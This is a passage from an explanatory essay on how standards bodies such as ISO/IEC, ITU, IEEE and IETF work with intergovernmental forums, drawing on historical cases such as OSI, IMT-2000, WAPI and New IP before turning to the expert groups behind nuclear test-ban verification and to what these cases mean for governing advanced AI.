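# How technical standards bodies and multilateral forums interact in governing advanced AI

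## What standards bodies and multilateral forums do, and how they depend on each other

A standard is a published technical specification or procedure, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the steps a laboratory follows to measure lead in drinking water. Standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes them binding. Standards bodies are organisations that write standards by an agreed procedure. Two of the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also write standards for computing and communications.

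A multilateral forum is a standing or recurring meeting of governments that sets shared political aims. The UN General Assembly is open to all states, while the members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, choose who may join. The texts these forums produce tend to be broad because governments that disagree have to be able to accept them. In March 2024, for example, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. Before an engineer can test a product against those terms, somebody has to settle which systems the text covers, which properties make one safe enough, how to measure them and what result counts as a pass.

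Standards bodies do that kind of work, but they cannot order anyone to use the result, and a committee of engineers has no obvious right to decide how much risk a society should accept. They need governments for both, and governments change their policies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same three adjectives and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, to write guidelines explaining what they meant in practice. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

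### How ISO and IEC write a standard

Each country has one national body in ISO or IEC, which casts the country's vote. Some national bodies, such as China's, are government agencies, while the American one is a private non-profit association. A national body may join a committee as a participating member, which votes and sends experts, or as an observing member, which receives the drafts and may comment. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single rulebook would replace the two organisations' partly separate rules from 5 October. The two organisations published it as the 21st edition of their joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026).

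Work starts with a proposal from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the organisations' own management, or an outside organisation with the closest grade of liaison. Intergovernmental organisations can also take a looser grade, which lets them comment but not vote or propose work. A summit of heads of government has no standing. Committees must consider outside requests when they plan their work, but a request becomes a project only if the national bodies vote for it.

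That first vote lasts 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens it. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and at least five of them (four on a small committee) must promise to provide experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if it comes with a written reason.

The experts then write a working draft. National bodies nominate them and their employers usually pay for their time, but ISO treats them as independent experts rather than national delegates. Once the group agrees on a text, the whole committee has eight to 16 weeks to comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment, and new drafts may follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus. Consensus here means general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a real attempt to reconcile the arguments.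 Opponents have a right to be heard and may appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership decides whether their opposition is important enough to count. If the experts already agree, the chair may skip the committee stage.

The enquiry ballot comes next, and every national body may vote in it, including those that never joined the committee. It lasts 12 weeks. To pass, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are votes against that lack technical comments. If 30 participating members and 20 other national bodies vote, the draft needs 20 favourable votes from the 30, and it fails if 13 of the 50 vote against. Ten participating members therefore cannot block it alone, but they can if three other national bodies join them. A draft that passes and needs no technical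 change goes straight to publication. Otherwise it goes to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds, after which nobody may change the substance.

ISO/IEC 29500, the standard for Microsoft's Office document formats, failed to meet these thresholds in its first ballot in September 2007. National bodies met to work through the comments and then had 30 days to change their votes. The trade magazine Quality Digest reported a final count of 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against.

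At their default lengths the ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, before any time for drafting. A whole project has usually taken about three years. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A long-time member of their information security subcommittee, writing in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, thinks the deadline will force better planning but also sees a new opening for obstruction: a national body that dislikes a standard can raise side issues until the time runs out. (The writer calls this a somewhat cynical personal opinion, and the rule is too new to have a record.)

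Committees can work faster on some subjects. A committee that cannot yet agree on a full standard may publish a lesser document called a Technical Specification. It may also adopt another organisation's text if that text fills a recognised gap.

### ITU, IEEE and IETF

ITU, which has 194 member states, is the only UN agency that admits companies as members. By ITU's count, more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations take part. A full Sector Member may join all the work of one of ITU's three sectors (radio, standards and development), while a cheaper Associate membership covers a single study group, according to ITU's *Participation*. ITU processes a company's application only after the company's own government has approved it.

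ITU has used a fast approval procedure for most of its standards since 2001. When a study group considers a draft mature, ITU posts it for four weeks of comment. If nobody raises a substantive issue, the draft becomes a standard; otherwise, experts revise it and a further three-week review follows. ITU's *Standards approval* gives an average of two months. That figure excludes drafting, so it isn't directly comparable with the three years at ISO. Drafts with regulatory implications, which could well include standards meant to support an AI law, have to go through an older, slower procedure in which the member states decide.

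IEEE is a professional association, and governments have no special status in it. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual* of IEEE SA, its standards arm, the voters on a draft are either individuals or entities such as companies. At least three-quarters of the voters must return a ballot, and at least three-quarters of the votes for and against must be in favour. Voters are classified by interest, such as producer or user, and no category may make up more than a third of them. Participants must disclose who employs them. When individuals draft a standard, IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require only the working group's officers to hold paid membership.

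The IETF, which writes the internet's core protocols, has no members and does not count votes. Anyone can take part as an individual volunteer by joining a working group's mailing list. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes a tradition of "rough consensus" that rejects majority rule, so people in meetings hum to show support for an option instead of raising hands. The IETF AIPREF Working Group works on how websites can state their wishes about AI use of their content. Its guide for newcomers, *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*, warns that participants frown on anyone who claims to represent an employer.

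These differences in membership affect how a forum can get technical work done. Governments that agree on something at the UN in New York can push for it at ITU, where they are members. At ISO and IEC, they have to persuade national bodies, some of which are private. They have nobody to instruct at the IETF, so an official who wants a result there has to take part and argue for it.

### How a forum can give a standard force

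Governments can give people reason to follow a voluntary standard in several ways, most directly by citing it in law. A regulator can make the standard compulsory, or leave it optional and give a legal advantage to those who use it, as the EU does with its harmonised standards. When several countries cite the same standard, a company can satisfy all of them with one set of tests. Faveri and colleagues count this among the main forms of what they call regulatory interoperability.

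A treaty can do the same for many states at once. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, governments adopt technical standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and a state that does not comply with a standard must notify the agency of the difference. States can still depart from the standards, but airlines and other governments learn where they do.

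Governments can use public procurement to promote a standard without imposing a new obligation on anyone. They can write the standard into software contracts, and suppliers who want the sale will meet it. Faveri and colleagues class this under the "power of the purse", as opposed to the "power of the pen" that legislators use, and note that several US states have added procurement requirements for AI. Companies with no interest in government contracts can ignore such requirements.

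Forums can also publicly list countries that do not comply. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes recommendations against money laundering, has assessors check whether countries follow them, and publishes the names of those with serious weaknesses. No treaty makes the recommendations binding. The list works because banks treat dealings with the named countries as riskier and more expensive.

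Trade law is a less visible but important way for ISO and IEC standards to gain status. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a course for officials, describes the agreement's purpose as stopping product rules from becoming unnecessary obstacles to trade while leaving governments room to protect health, safety and national security. Under Article 2.4, as set out in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a member that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis" if the standard exists or its completion is imminent. A member may depart from the standard if it would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography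 or a fundamental technological problem.

Article 2.4 therefore applies only once a country has decided to regulate. Article 2.5 adds an incentive to follow the international standard. A regulation that does so and pursues a legitimate objective is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so a complaint against it is hard to win.

The case lawyers usually cite is a dispute over sardines. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. The international food standard also let sellers use the name for related species if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin. Peru, which exports a Pacific species, brought a complaint, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the European side because it had not based its rule on the standard, and the standard would have protected consumers from confusion well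 enough.

The agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count as international, but a WTO committee has set six principles for identifying them. ISO and IEC list these at the front of their Directives: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. A standard that a small group of countries writes in private would struggle to meet the openness principle, which gives even the G7 a reason to send technical work to a body with wide membership.

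It is uncertain how far these rules apply to AI. The agreement covers goods, but many customers use an AI model as a service over a network, which may fall under different trade rules. The parallel rule on conformity assessment (the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a standard) lists national security first among the reasons for departing from it, and governments increasingly describe advanced AI in those terms. Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the outcome by appealing.

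### What standards bodies give forums in return

The most basic contribution is a shared definition. By January 2025, some 13 US states had issued executive orders on AI, mostly about its use in government. Faveri and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, that the orders do not define AI consistently. As a result, one state's order can cover a system that another's does not. The problem is worse between countries that distrust each other, since each can interpret an undefined term in its own favour and claim to have kept its commitments.

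A rule also needs a measurement. New York City passed a law in 2021 that bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The council had not laid down how to calculate bias, and enforcement began only in July 2023, after a city agency had written the method. Its central figure is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

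If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Two auditors with the same data will get the same number. But the city set no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

That gap shows where technical work becomes political. Statisticians can work out how to compute a ratio, but whether 0.75 is acceptable is a political question, and a standard used as a test must either set a pass mark or leave someone else to choose one. Defenders of the standards route argue that its procedures at least open such choices to comment and a vote, and that legislators would set the numbers with less knowledge and revise them less often. Critics object that those who can afford to send experts to years of meetings are mostly large companies, and that few citizens will ever read a committee draft. Both sides are right,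 which suggests that elected governments should set the level of protection and standards bodies should work out how to measure it, though governments often fail to do their part.

### Why advanced AI strains both

The most obvious difficulty is timing, because companies replace their most capable models within months, while ISO and IEC allow three years for a standard and a government negotiation can take as long. Published standards can also become outdated. Standards bodies generally review them at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that tracks work in the field. From May 2027, ISO will replace its systematic review with dates that each committee manages, so a committee can move faster if it has the will and the people. Standards for how a company manages risk will age more slowly than standards that name a specific test, because the management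 steps stay the same when the model changes. However, risk management standards are less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe.

Tests of AI models are still immature. For a test to become a standard, different laboratories should be able to run it on the same item and get about the same answer. ISO and IEC suspend a project's deadline while laboratories run trials to check this. Such trials are routine for a steel bar, but an AI model's score can shift with the wording of the instructions, the tools it may use and the number of attempts the tester allows, and specialists do not yet agree how to set these. IEEE offers a trial-use standard for technologies so new that the concepts must develop alongside them. It lapses after three years unless IEEE converts it into a full standard. A government could cite a trial-use standard in guidance, but it would be rash to put one into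 a treaty.

Knowledge is also concentrated, because only a few companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and they hold much of the evidence about how these models behave. The standards bodies' rules partly address this. ISO and IEC can waive the minimum number of countries that must supply experts when very few countries have the knowledge, and IEEE's one-third limit stops developers from outvoting everyone else. But a voting limit doesn't give the other members access to the evidence. If only the developer has seen the test results, an official or academic on the committee cannot easily dispute the developer's account of them, and a diplomat is even less able to.

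Faveri and Marchant have catalogued more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards, and firms complain that they cannot tell which to follow. The confusion is real, though Google's charitable arm funded the report that cites this count, and large technology companies have an interest in fewer and more uniform rules. Most of these standards will not affect anyone's conduct unless a government, a customer or a court gives them weight.

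Whether a forum and a standards body have worked well together comes down to five questions:

1. Who asked for the technical work? A request from a government that intends to use the result carries more weight than a general appeal in a communiqué.
2. Who did it? The answer covers the organisation and also the people in the room, their employers and the countries that had no one there.
3. What made it count? It may have been a law, a trade rule, a treaty, a contract, a public list, or only the convenience of using what everyone else uses.
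4. How did anyone check compliance? A company may declare its own conformity, pay an outside auditor or admit inspectors, and these differ greatly in what they can detect.
5. What came of it? Publication is easy to establish. It takes more evidence to show that companies or states then behaved differently.

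## Internet, Wi-Fi and mobile standards: when governments helped and when they did not

Governments have negotiated communications standards since 1865, when 20 European states founded the telegraph union that later became ITU. Governments have had mixed results with computer networks and mobile phones. In the 1980s they backed a set of network standards that lost to those of the internet. In the 1990s they worked with industry on third-generation mobile phones, which reached the market. China then failed to win international approval for its own Wi-Fi security standard, and ITU's members twice quarrelled over the internet.

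Internet engineers often conclude from this history that standards succeed when politicians stay away from them. The details support something narrower.

### OSI and TCP/IP

In the early 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data, and IBM and the telephone monopolies were planning networks that would protect their existing business. An international group of researchers designed a common protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data) and submitted it in 1975 to the telephone standards committee that is now part of the ITU. The committee rejected it as too risky and untested.

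The researchers then split, as the historian Andrew Russell recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). Vint Cerf, who had chaired the group, went to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed the internet protocols, TCP/IP, with a small circle of contractors. Many of the others turned to ISO, which set up a committee on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in 1977. The British computer industry had requested the committee, with support from American and French representatives.

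OSI's designers divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate committees could work on each. Every standard had to pass through four stages of drafting, and any interested party could take part, including IBM. According to one American participant, IBM's delegates were expert at steering other people's quarrels to suit the company.

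The worst dispute was over how data should travel. Computer scientists wanted each packet of data to be routed separately, while telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a path first, as it does for a call. The committees could not agree, so they included both options. This made OSI larger and more complicated, and two products could both follow the standards and still be unable to exchange data.

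Governments across Europe, North America and Asia supported OSI anyway. Even the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted the National Research Council's (1985) advice to move to OSI. The council acknowledged that OSI's transport protocol, though partly derived from TCP, was incompatible with it, so the move meant replacing working software. In 1988 the Commerce Department announced that federal agencies would have to buy OSI products from August 1990. The rule became known as GOSIP, after the Government OSI Profile, which listed the OSI options agencies should buy.

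A 1991 guide, *GOSIP Overview*, called the rule "compulsory and binding", but the rule had large gaps. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), published in the month the rule took effect, pointed out that it covered only new networks and major upgrades. Agencies could run other protocols alongside OSI, and the head of an agency could waive the rule altogether. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued the profile but was not responsible for enforcing it. Cerf was not neutral, and he recalled in *GOSIP & compliance* (Cerf, 2022) that the 1990 memo was meant to let TCP/IP continue indefinitely while OSI matured.

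Another network engineer, Carpenter (2013), reports in *OSI* having heard that one laboratory had to buy OSI software but did not have to open the box. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with Bradner's (1994) observation in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* that use of TCP/IP kept growing despite the rule.

Before ARPA required TCP/IP on its network, it paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol, and contractors had to switch to stay connected. Agencies buying OSI in 1990 faced no such deadline and had less to switch to, because the OSI standards for routing, network management and directories were still incomplete.

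People involved disagree about what hurt OSI most. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015), which honours the winning side, blames slow committees and credits the internet's developers with continuously testing prototype code. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, thinks such accounts overemphasise procedure and gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start, since people prefer to join the network that already has more users. Price also mattered, because companies could use TCP/IP for free, while ISO sold paper copies of the OSI standards.

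Russell's own explanation is that OSI was too open, because ISO's rules let every rival take part. The internet's designers had to satisfy only the Defense Department, according to a summary of Russell's later book quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026). These explanations are compatible, since the open process took years and a free alternative that already worked gained users in the meantime. In 1989 a leading OSI supporter gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

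In 1993 NIST appointed a panel to reconsider the purchasing rule. Its draft report drew 81 comments. American organisations favoured it by two to one and foreign ones opposed it by three to one, according to slides that a panel member from NASA showed to the IETF. The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (May 1995) dropped the OSI requirement and listed the IETF beside ISO and ITU as a source of open standards that agencies could use.

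### IMT-2000 and third-generation mobile phones

Earlier mobile networks differed from region to region, and a phone bought in one often did not work in another. ITU wanted the third generation, which it called IMT-2000, to work worldwide. It divided the labour as follows:

1. ITU set the requirements. A network had to carry 144 kilobits per second to a user in a vehicle, 384 to someone walking and 2 megabits to someone standing still. Qualcomm (1997) quoted these figures when it and three other manufacturers announced a design to meet them.
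2. In April 1997 ITU invited proposals for the radio technology, and sent out a timetable, a summary of the requirements and forms for describing a design. ITU's *Harmonization activities related to IMT-2000 Radio Transmission Technologies* (1998) lists sixteen entries, ten for networks on land and six for satellites. Standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea sent proposals, as did a Chinese research academy.
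3. Evaluators had until 30 September 1998 to compare the designs with the requirements. All the proposals met the minimum, according to ITU's *Key characteristics for the International Mobile Telecommunications-2000 (IMT-2000) radio interfaces* (2001), so this step eliminated nobody.
4. In March 1999 ITU's members met in Fortaleza, Brazil, and agreed on the main features of what ITU called "a single flexible standard". It allowed several different radio methods.
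5. In June 1999 ITU asked outside bodies for the detailed specifications, as a document circulated by 3GPP (1999) records. 3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project, is an alliance of regional standards bodies. It submitted its text through an individual member of ITU.
6. In 2000 ITU published a standard covering five radio designs for use on land. For most of the engineering detail it refers readers to the outside specifications. Each regional body signs a form, reproduced by 3GPP, certifying that its own standards match.
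7. Governments provided the radio frequencies. At an ITU conference in Istanbul they approved additional spectrum after three weeks of "hard negotiations", according to ITU's *Thumbs up for IMT-2000* (2000).

ITU chose this arrangement mainly to save time. ITU's *Detailed specifications of the radio interfaces of International Mobile Telecommunications-2000 (IMT-2000)* (2001) describes it as the best way to meet "aggressive schedules". The outside bodies already had the engineers and could revise their specifications without a new negotiation between governments. ITU kept control of the requirements and the list of approved designs. Its member states kept control of the spectrum, which gave manufacturers good reason to cooperate because mobile networks cannot operate without it.

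The process became political at step four. Most of the leading designs used CDMA, a method in which many phones share a frequency and a code separates their signals. Ericsson of Sweden and Qualcomm of the United States both claimed essential patents on it. ITU requires patent holders to state whether they will license their patents on reasonable terms, and ITU (1998) warned in December that it would exclude designs without such a statement. Meanwhile, the American government was urging Europe not to impose a single wireless standard, according to a headline in Tech Insider's *Mobile* archive.

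In February 1999, business leaders and officials from both sides reached a compromise at the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a forum for trade disputes. They put the competing designs under a single IMT-2000 label so that "Nobody then need lose face", as Ericsson's *A stroke of genius* puts it. ITU accepted a similar arrangement the following month. Ericsson and Qualcomm also settled their patent dispute but still disagreed on several technical points, including the chip rate, which determines how much bandwidth the signal occupies. RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm, Ericsson Leave Others to Decide Chip Rate* reported that they left these points to the rest of the industry. The network operators, who would have to buy the equipment, then agreed on a way to harmonise the designs. ITU's *Major progress in Beijing on standardization of IMT-2000* (1999) records that participants urged 3GPP and the other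 bodies to adopt it.

The result was less than ITU had hoped for, because a phone built for one of the five designs would not work on another unless its maker paid to include both. But ITU got usable standards close to its target date of 2000, and it later used much the same division of labour for the fourth and fifth generations.

### WAPI and the Wi-Fi ballot

IEEE writes the 802.11 standards for Wi-Fi. The first version had weak encryption, which researchers broke in 2001, and IEEE began work on a replacement, 802.11i. China developed its own replacement, WAPI, and in 2003 made it mandatory for Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country. The rule would have required foreign manufacturers to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to slides by Ellinger (2006). The manufacturers objected to sharing their designs with potential competitors, and the American government took up their case.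 After trade talks in April 2004, China postponed the rule indefinitely.

China then sought international approval for WAPI. ISO and IEC put WAPI and 802.11i to parallel votes under their fast-track procedure, in which national bodies vote on a text that another organisation has finished. Voting on WAPI ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005).

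WAPI needed a two-thirds majority. According to Silicon Semiconductor, it received 8 favourable votes from 30 national bodies, while 802.11i received 24 from 31. Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO* gives 802.11i's share as 86 per cent, which is consistent with those figures if three of the 31 abstained, because ISO does not count abstentions.

The Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of "dirty tricks" within days, Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported. The group said the backers of 802.11i had given national bodies false information about WAPI during the vote, breaching ISO's rules and ethics. China appealed and offered 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled ISO and its members, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The appeal also alleged insults,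 intimidation and threats, Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI* reported. One Chinese expert argued that countries had voted to protect the market's dominant companies, especially Intel.

IEEE objected to how China had developed WAPI. According to documents Tech Monitor obtained, IEEE's working group complained that outsiders had not been able to review the proposal openly, that WAPI would not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and that it carried intellectual property risks. IEEE also offered to help harmonise WAPI with existing standards.

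IEEE was campaigning for its own standard against China's, so national bodies had reason to treat its technical advice with caution. But the incompatibility was real and would have put off many countries whatever IEEE told them. According to Ellinger's timeline, ISO and IEC confirmed the result in June 2006 and published 802.11i the next month. The vote also weakened China's position under the WTO rules on technical barriers to trade, because 802.11i was now the relevant international standard.

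Despite the decision, the China National Body stated in 2009 that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard. A letter from the chair of IEEE's Wi-Fi working group shows that IEEE was still answering Chinese objections to a later edition of the Wi-Fi standard 16 years after the vote (Stanley, 2022). Outside China, manufacturers built 802.11i into nearly every Wi-Fi device under the trade name WPA2.

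### The 2012 telecommunication treaty and New IP

ITU also administers a treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which governments last agreed on in 1988, before most people had heard of the internet. They met in Dubai in December 2012 to update it, with 1,275 proposals to consider. Eighty-nine states signed the revised treaty and 55 did not (Khalil, 2012).

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia led the refusals. They objected to late changes that would extend the treaty to the internet, according to eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*. The final text included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which the American side feared governments could use to justify censorship. A non-binding resolution on ITU's role in the internet accompanied the treaty. CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to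 Be Done* (2012) explained that negotiators had weakened the disputed passages considerably, but the states that refused wanted nothing about the internet in the treaty.

ITU's list of signatories includes Brazil, Argentina, South Korea and Jamaica as well as China, Russia and Iran, so the split was not simply between democracies and authoritarian states. Many developing countries wanted a say in how the internet was run, and each of them has a vote at ITU.

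The practical effect was small. According to ITU, states that did not join the new treaty remain bound by the 1988 treaty, which also governs their dealings with states that joined. Internet traffic kept crossing borders between the two groups because it depends on IETF protocols and contracts between network operators, and the new treaty changed neither.

The next attempt came in September 2019, when Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that ITU design a new network with new protocols, which they called "New IP" (Internet Society, 2020). An ITU group had been studying what networks might need by 2030, including support for holographic calls and near-instant responses in emergencies, and Huawei presented New IP as the way to meet those needs.

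The IETF replied on 30 March 2020 in *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*. According to the text published by CERNET (2020), China's education and research network, the IETF argued that replacing the existing protocols from the top down would be harmful and could split the internet into isolated networks. It saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs described, and it asked ITU to send people who wanted to change IETF technology to the IETF first. The Internet Society, which supports the IETF, also warned of networks that could not work together.

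These critics were protecting their own remit, but ETNO, the association of European telephone companies, also opposed the proposal, even though its members have long worked through ITU. Hogewoning's *Do We Need a New IP?* reports that the RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, used its own ITU membership to object. In July 2020 the supporters renamed the idea "Future Vertical Communications Networks", but ITU never took on the programme they had asked for.

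ITU's role in the internet is still in dispute. Before ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha, governments proposed changes to how they review the telecommunication treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the 179 participating states agreed on priorities for ITU's work. But CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that the closing announcement left questions about ITU's part in internet governance unresolved.

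### Did politics cause the failures?

Governments were heavily involved in the successes as well as the failures, so the failures alone do not bear out the engineers' view. Governments backed OSI, WAPI and New IP, which all lost to standards from the IETF or IEEE, where states have no special status. But the US Defense Department also paid for TCP/IP and forced its contractors to use it. American trade pressure helped keep the Chinese market open to ordinary Wi-Fi, and IMT-2000 needed a transatlantic trade compromise and an intergovernmental conference on spectrum.

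A better explanation is that governments did badly when they tried to replace a design that people were already using, or were about to use, with one that offered most of them no clear advantage. A buyer in 1990 could get more done with TCP/IP than with OSI. A Wi-Fi manufacturer outside China gained nothing from WAPI. New IP's supporters could not persuade even the telephone companies of the need for it.

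IMT-2000 shows that a political body can set requirements and leave the design to engineers, but it is only one case and it had unusual advantages. ITU could state its main requirement as a data rate, which any competent laboratory can measure. Its member states controlled the spectrum. And when the members could not agree on a single design, they could approve five and let the operators choose. A forum that wants to limit a danger is less able to compromise this way, because companies may pick the weakest approved option.

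AI safety standards also differ from all these cases in what adoption does for the adopter. Communications standards spread partly by themselves because every new user makes the network more useful to the others. In a very simplified form, a company will adopt one if

v × n > c

where n is the number of other users it can reach, v is what each connection is worth to it and c is the cost of adopting. As more people join, n rises, and the decision gets easier for whoever comes next. This was Chiappa's point about TCP/IP's head start.

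Most of the benefit of a safety standard goes to other people. A company acting only on its own interest will adopt one if

s × h > c

where h is the expected harm that the standard prevents and s is the share of that harm that the company would have had to bear. Suppose a test costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have borne 5 per cent. Society gains $90 million from the test, but the developer loses $5 million by running it. It may lose more if its competitors skip the test and release their models sooner.

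Courts can strengthen companies' incentive to follow safety standards by making them pay for the harm they cause, and insurers can do the same by charging careless companies more. Some customers will also pay extra for a certified product. The Wi-Fi security standard 802.11i spread widely without a law behind it in most countries, because a laptop and a router have to use the same security protocol to connect and manufacturers had to adopt it to sell compatible products. A few AI standards may spread in the same way. For example, companies that sell AI agents benefit from agreeing on how an agent proves its identity to another firm's software, which would also help to trace misuse. Tests for dangerous capabilities don't offer companies this compatibility benefit.

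Compliance is also harder to check in AI safety. A phone that departs from the radio specification will drop calls or fail to connect, and its owner will complain, but an AI model whose developer has skipped a safety test may work well for months. A forum that applied ITU's division of labour to AI safety would therefore need two things that ITU could largely do without: a reason for companies to bear the cost of safety work, and someone with enough access to check whether they had done it.

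## Expert groups in the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons talks

Disarmament negotiators have dealt with the problem of access for decades, because a state that breaks an arms treaty will usually try to hide it. They call the answer verification, which means that others check whether a state keeps its commitments. Two groups of government experts in Geneva worked on verification before any treaty required it. The Group of Scientific Experts met from 1976 to 1996 and designed a network of instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. The network works, but the treaty it serves has never entered into force. VEREX, which met in 1992 and 1993, examined whether anyone could verify the existing ban on biological weapons. The negotiations that followed collapsed in 2001, and that ban still has no verification system.

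### How the seismologists got a mandate

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, so seismologists can record it thousands of kilometres away. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss whether seismic stations could detect violations of a test ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 control posts on land. The posts would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), and inspectors would have checked the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side about 100. Each case could have meant foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, so both governments had a stake in the estimate.

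Official figures were not always reliable either. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected the first fully contained underground test from no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. Nobody built the control posts. In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. Most testing then moved underground.

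After another inconclusive expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. Sweden proposed a standing group under the Geneva negotiating body that is now the Conference on Disarmament, and that body set it up on 22 July 1976. Experts from non-member states could join on request, and one of those states, Norway, supplied the group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal. The group adopted its reports by consensus. Its mandate covered how states could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, while diplomats would decide whether to ban nuclear testing.

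The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed that more than 50 seismic stations send their data to international data centres over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. The centres would combine the data and send the results to every participating state. The weather network was slow but already reached most countries. To stay within its capacity, each station would routinely send only basic measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would supply the full recording on request.

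*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that this design became the basis of today's monitoring system. It is an insiders' account, since all three worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that contributed more than 100 papers to the group. NORSAR exists because the United States decided in the 1960s to pay for a large seismic station in Norway, where the geology favoured recording Soviet tests.

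Talks between the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union broke down around 1980, so the group had no negotiation to serve for more than a decade. Governments disagreed about whether it should continue without one. In a progress report, the Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded some delegations' view that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty. Others replied that such questions were outside a technical group's responsibilities. If the first view had prevailed, the diplomatic deadlock could have stopped the technical work too. The group noted both positions and agreed the next year to run a second worldwide test.

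### Three trials of the network

The group ran three such tests, mainly on natural earthquakes, using stations and staff that governments provided voluntarily.

| Dates | Participation | Data centres | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (near Washington) | The weather network could carry basic readings, but equipment and procedures needed more standardisation |
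| April to June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | The same three and Canberra | Full recordings improved the results, but four centres produced differing lists of events |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 50 to 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end | Arlington | A single centre could run continuously and hand its software over to a treaty organisation |

Instruments improved a great deal between the first two tests. Seismologists increasingly used arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose recordings a computer adds together. A passing seismic wave reaches all the instruments in a similar form, while the background noise at each one is mostly unrelated to the noise at the others. If an array has N instruments, then adding their recordings multiplies the signal by N but the noise by only about √N, so

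improvement in signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √N

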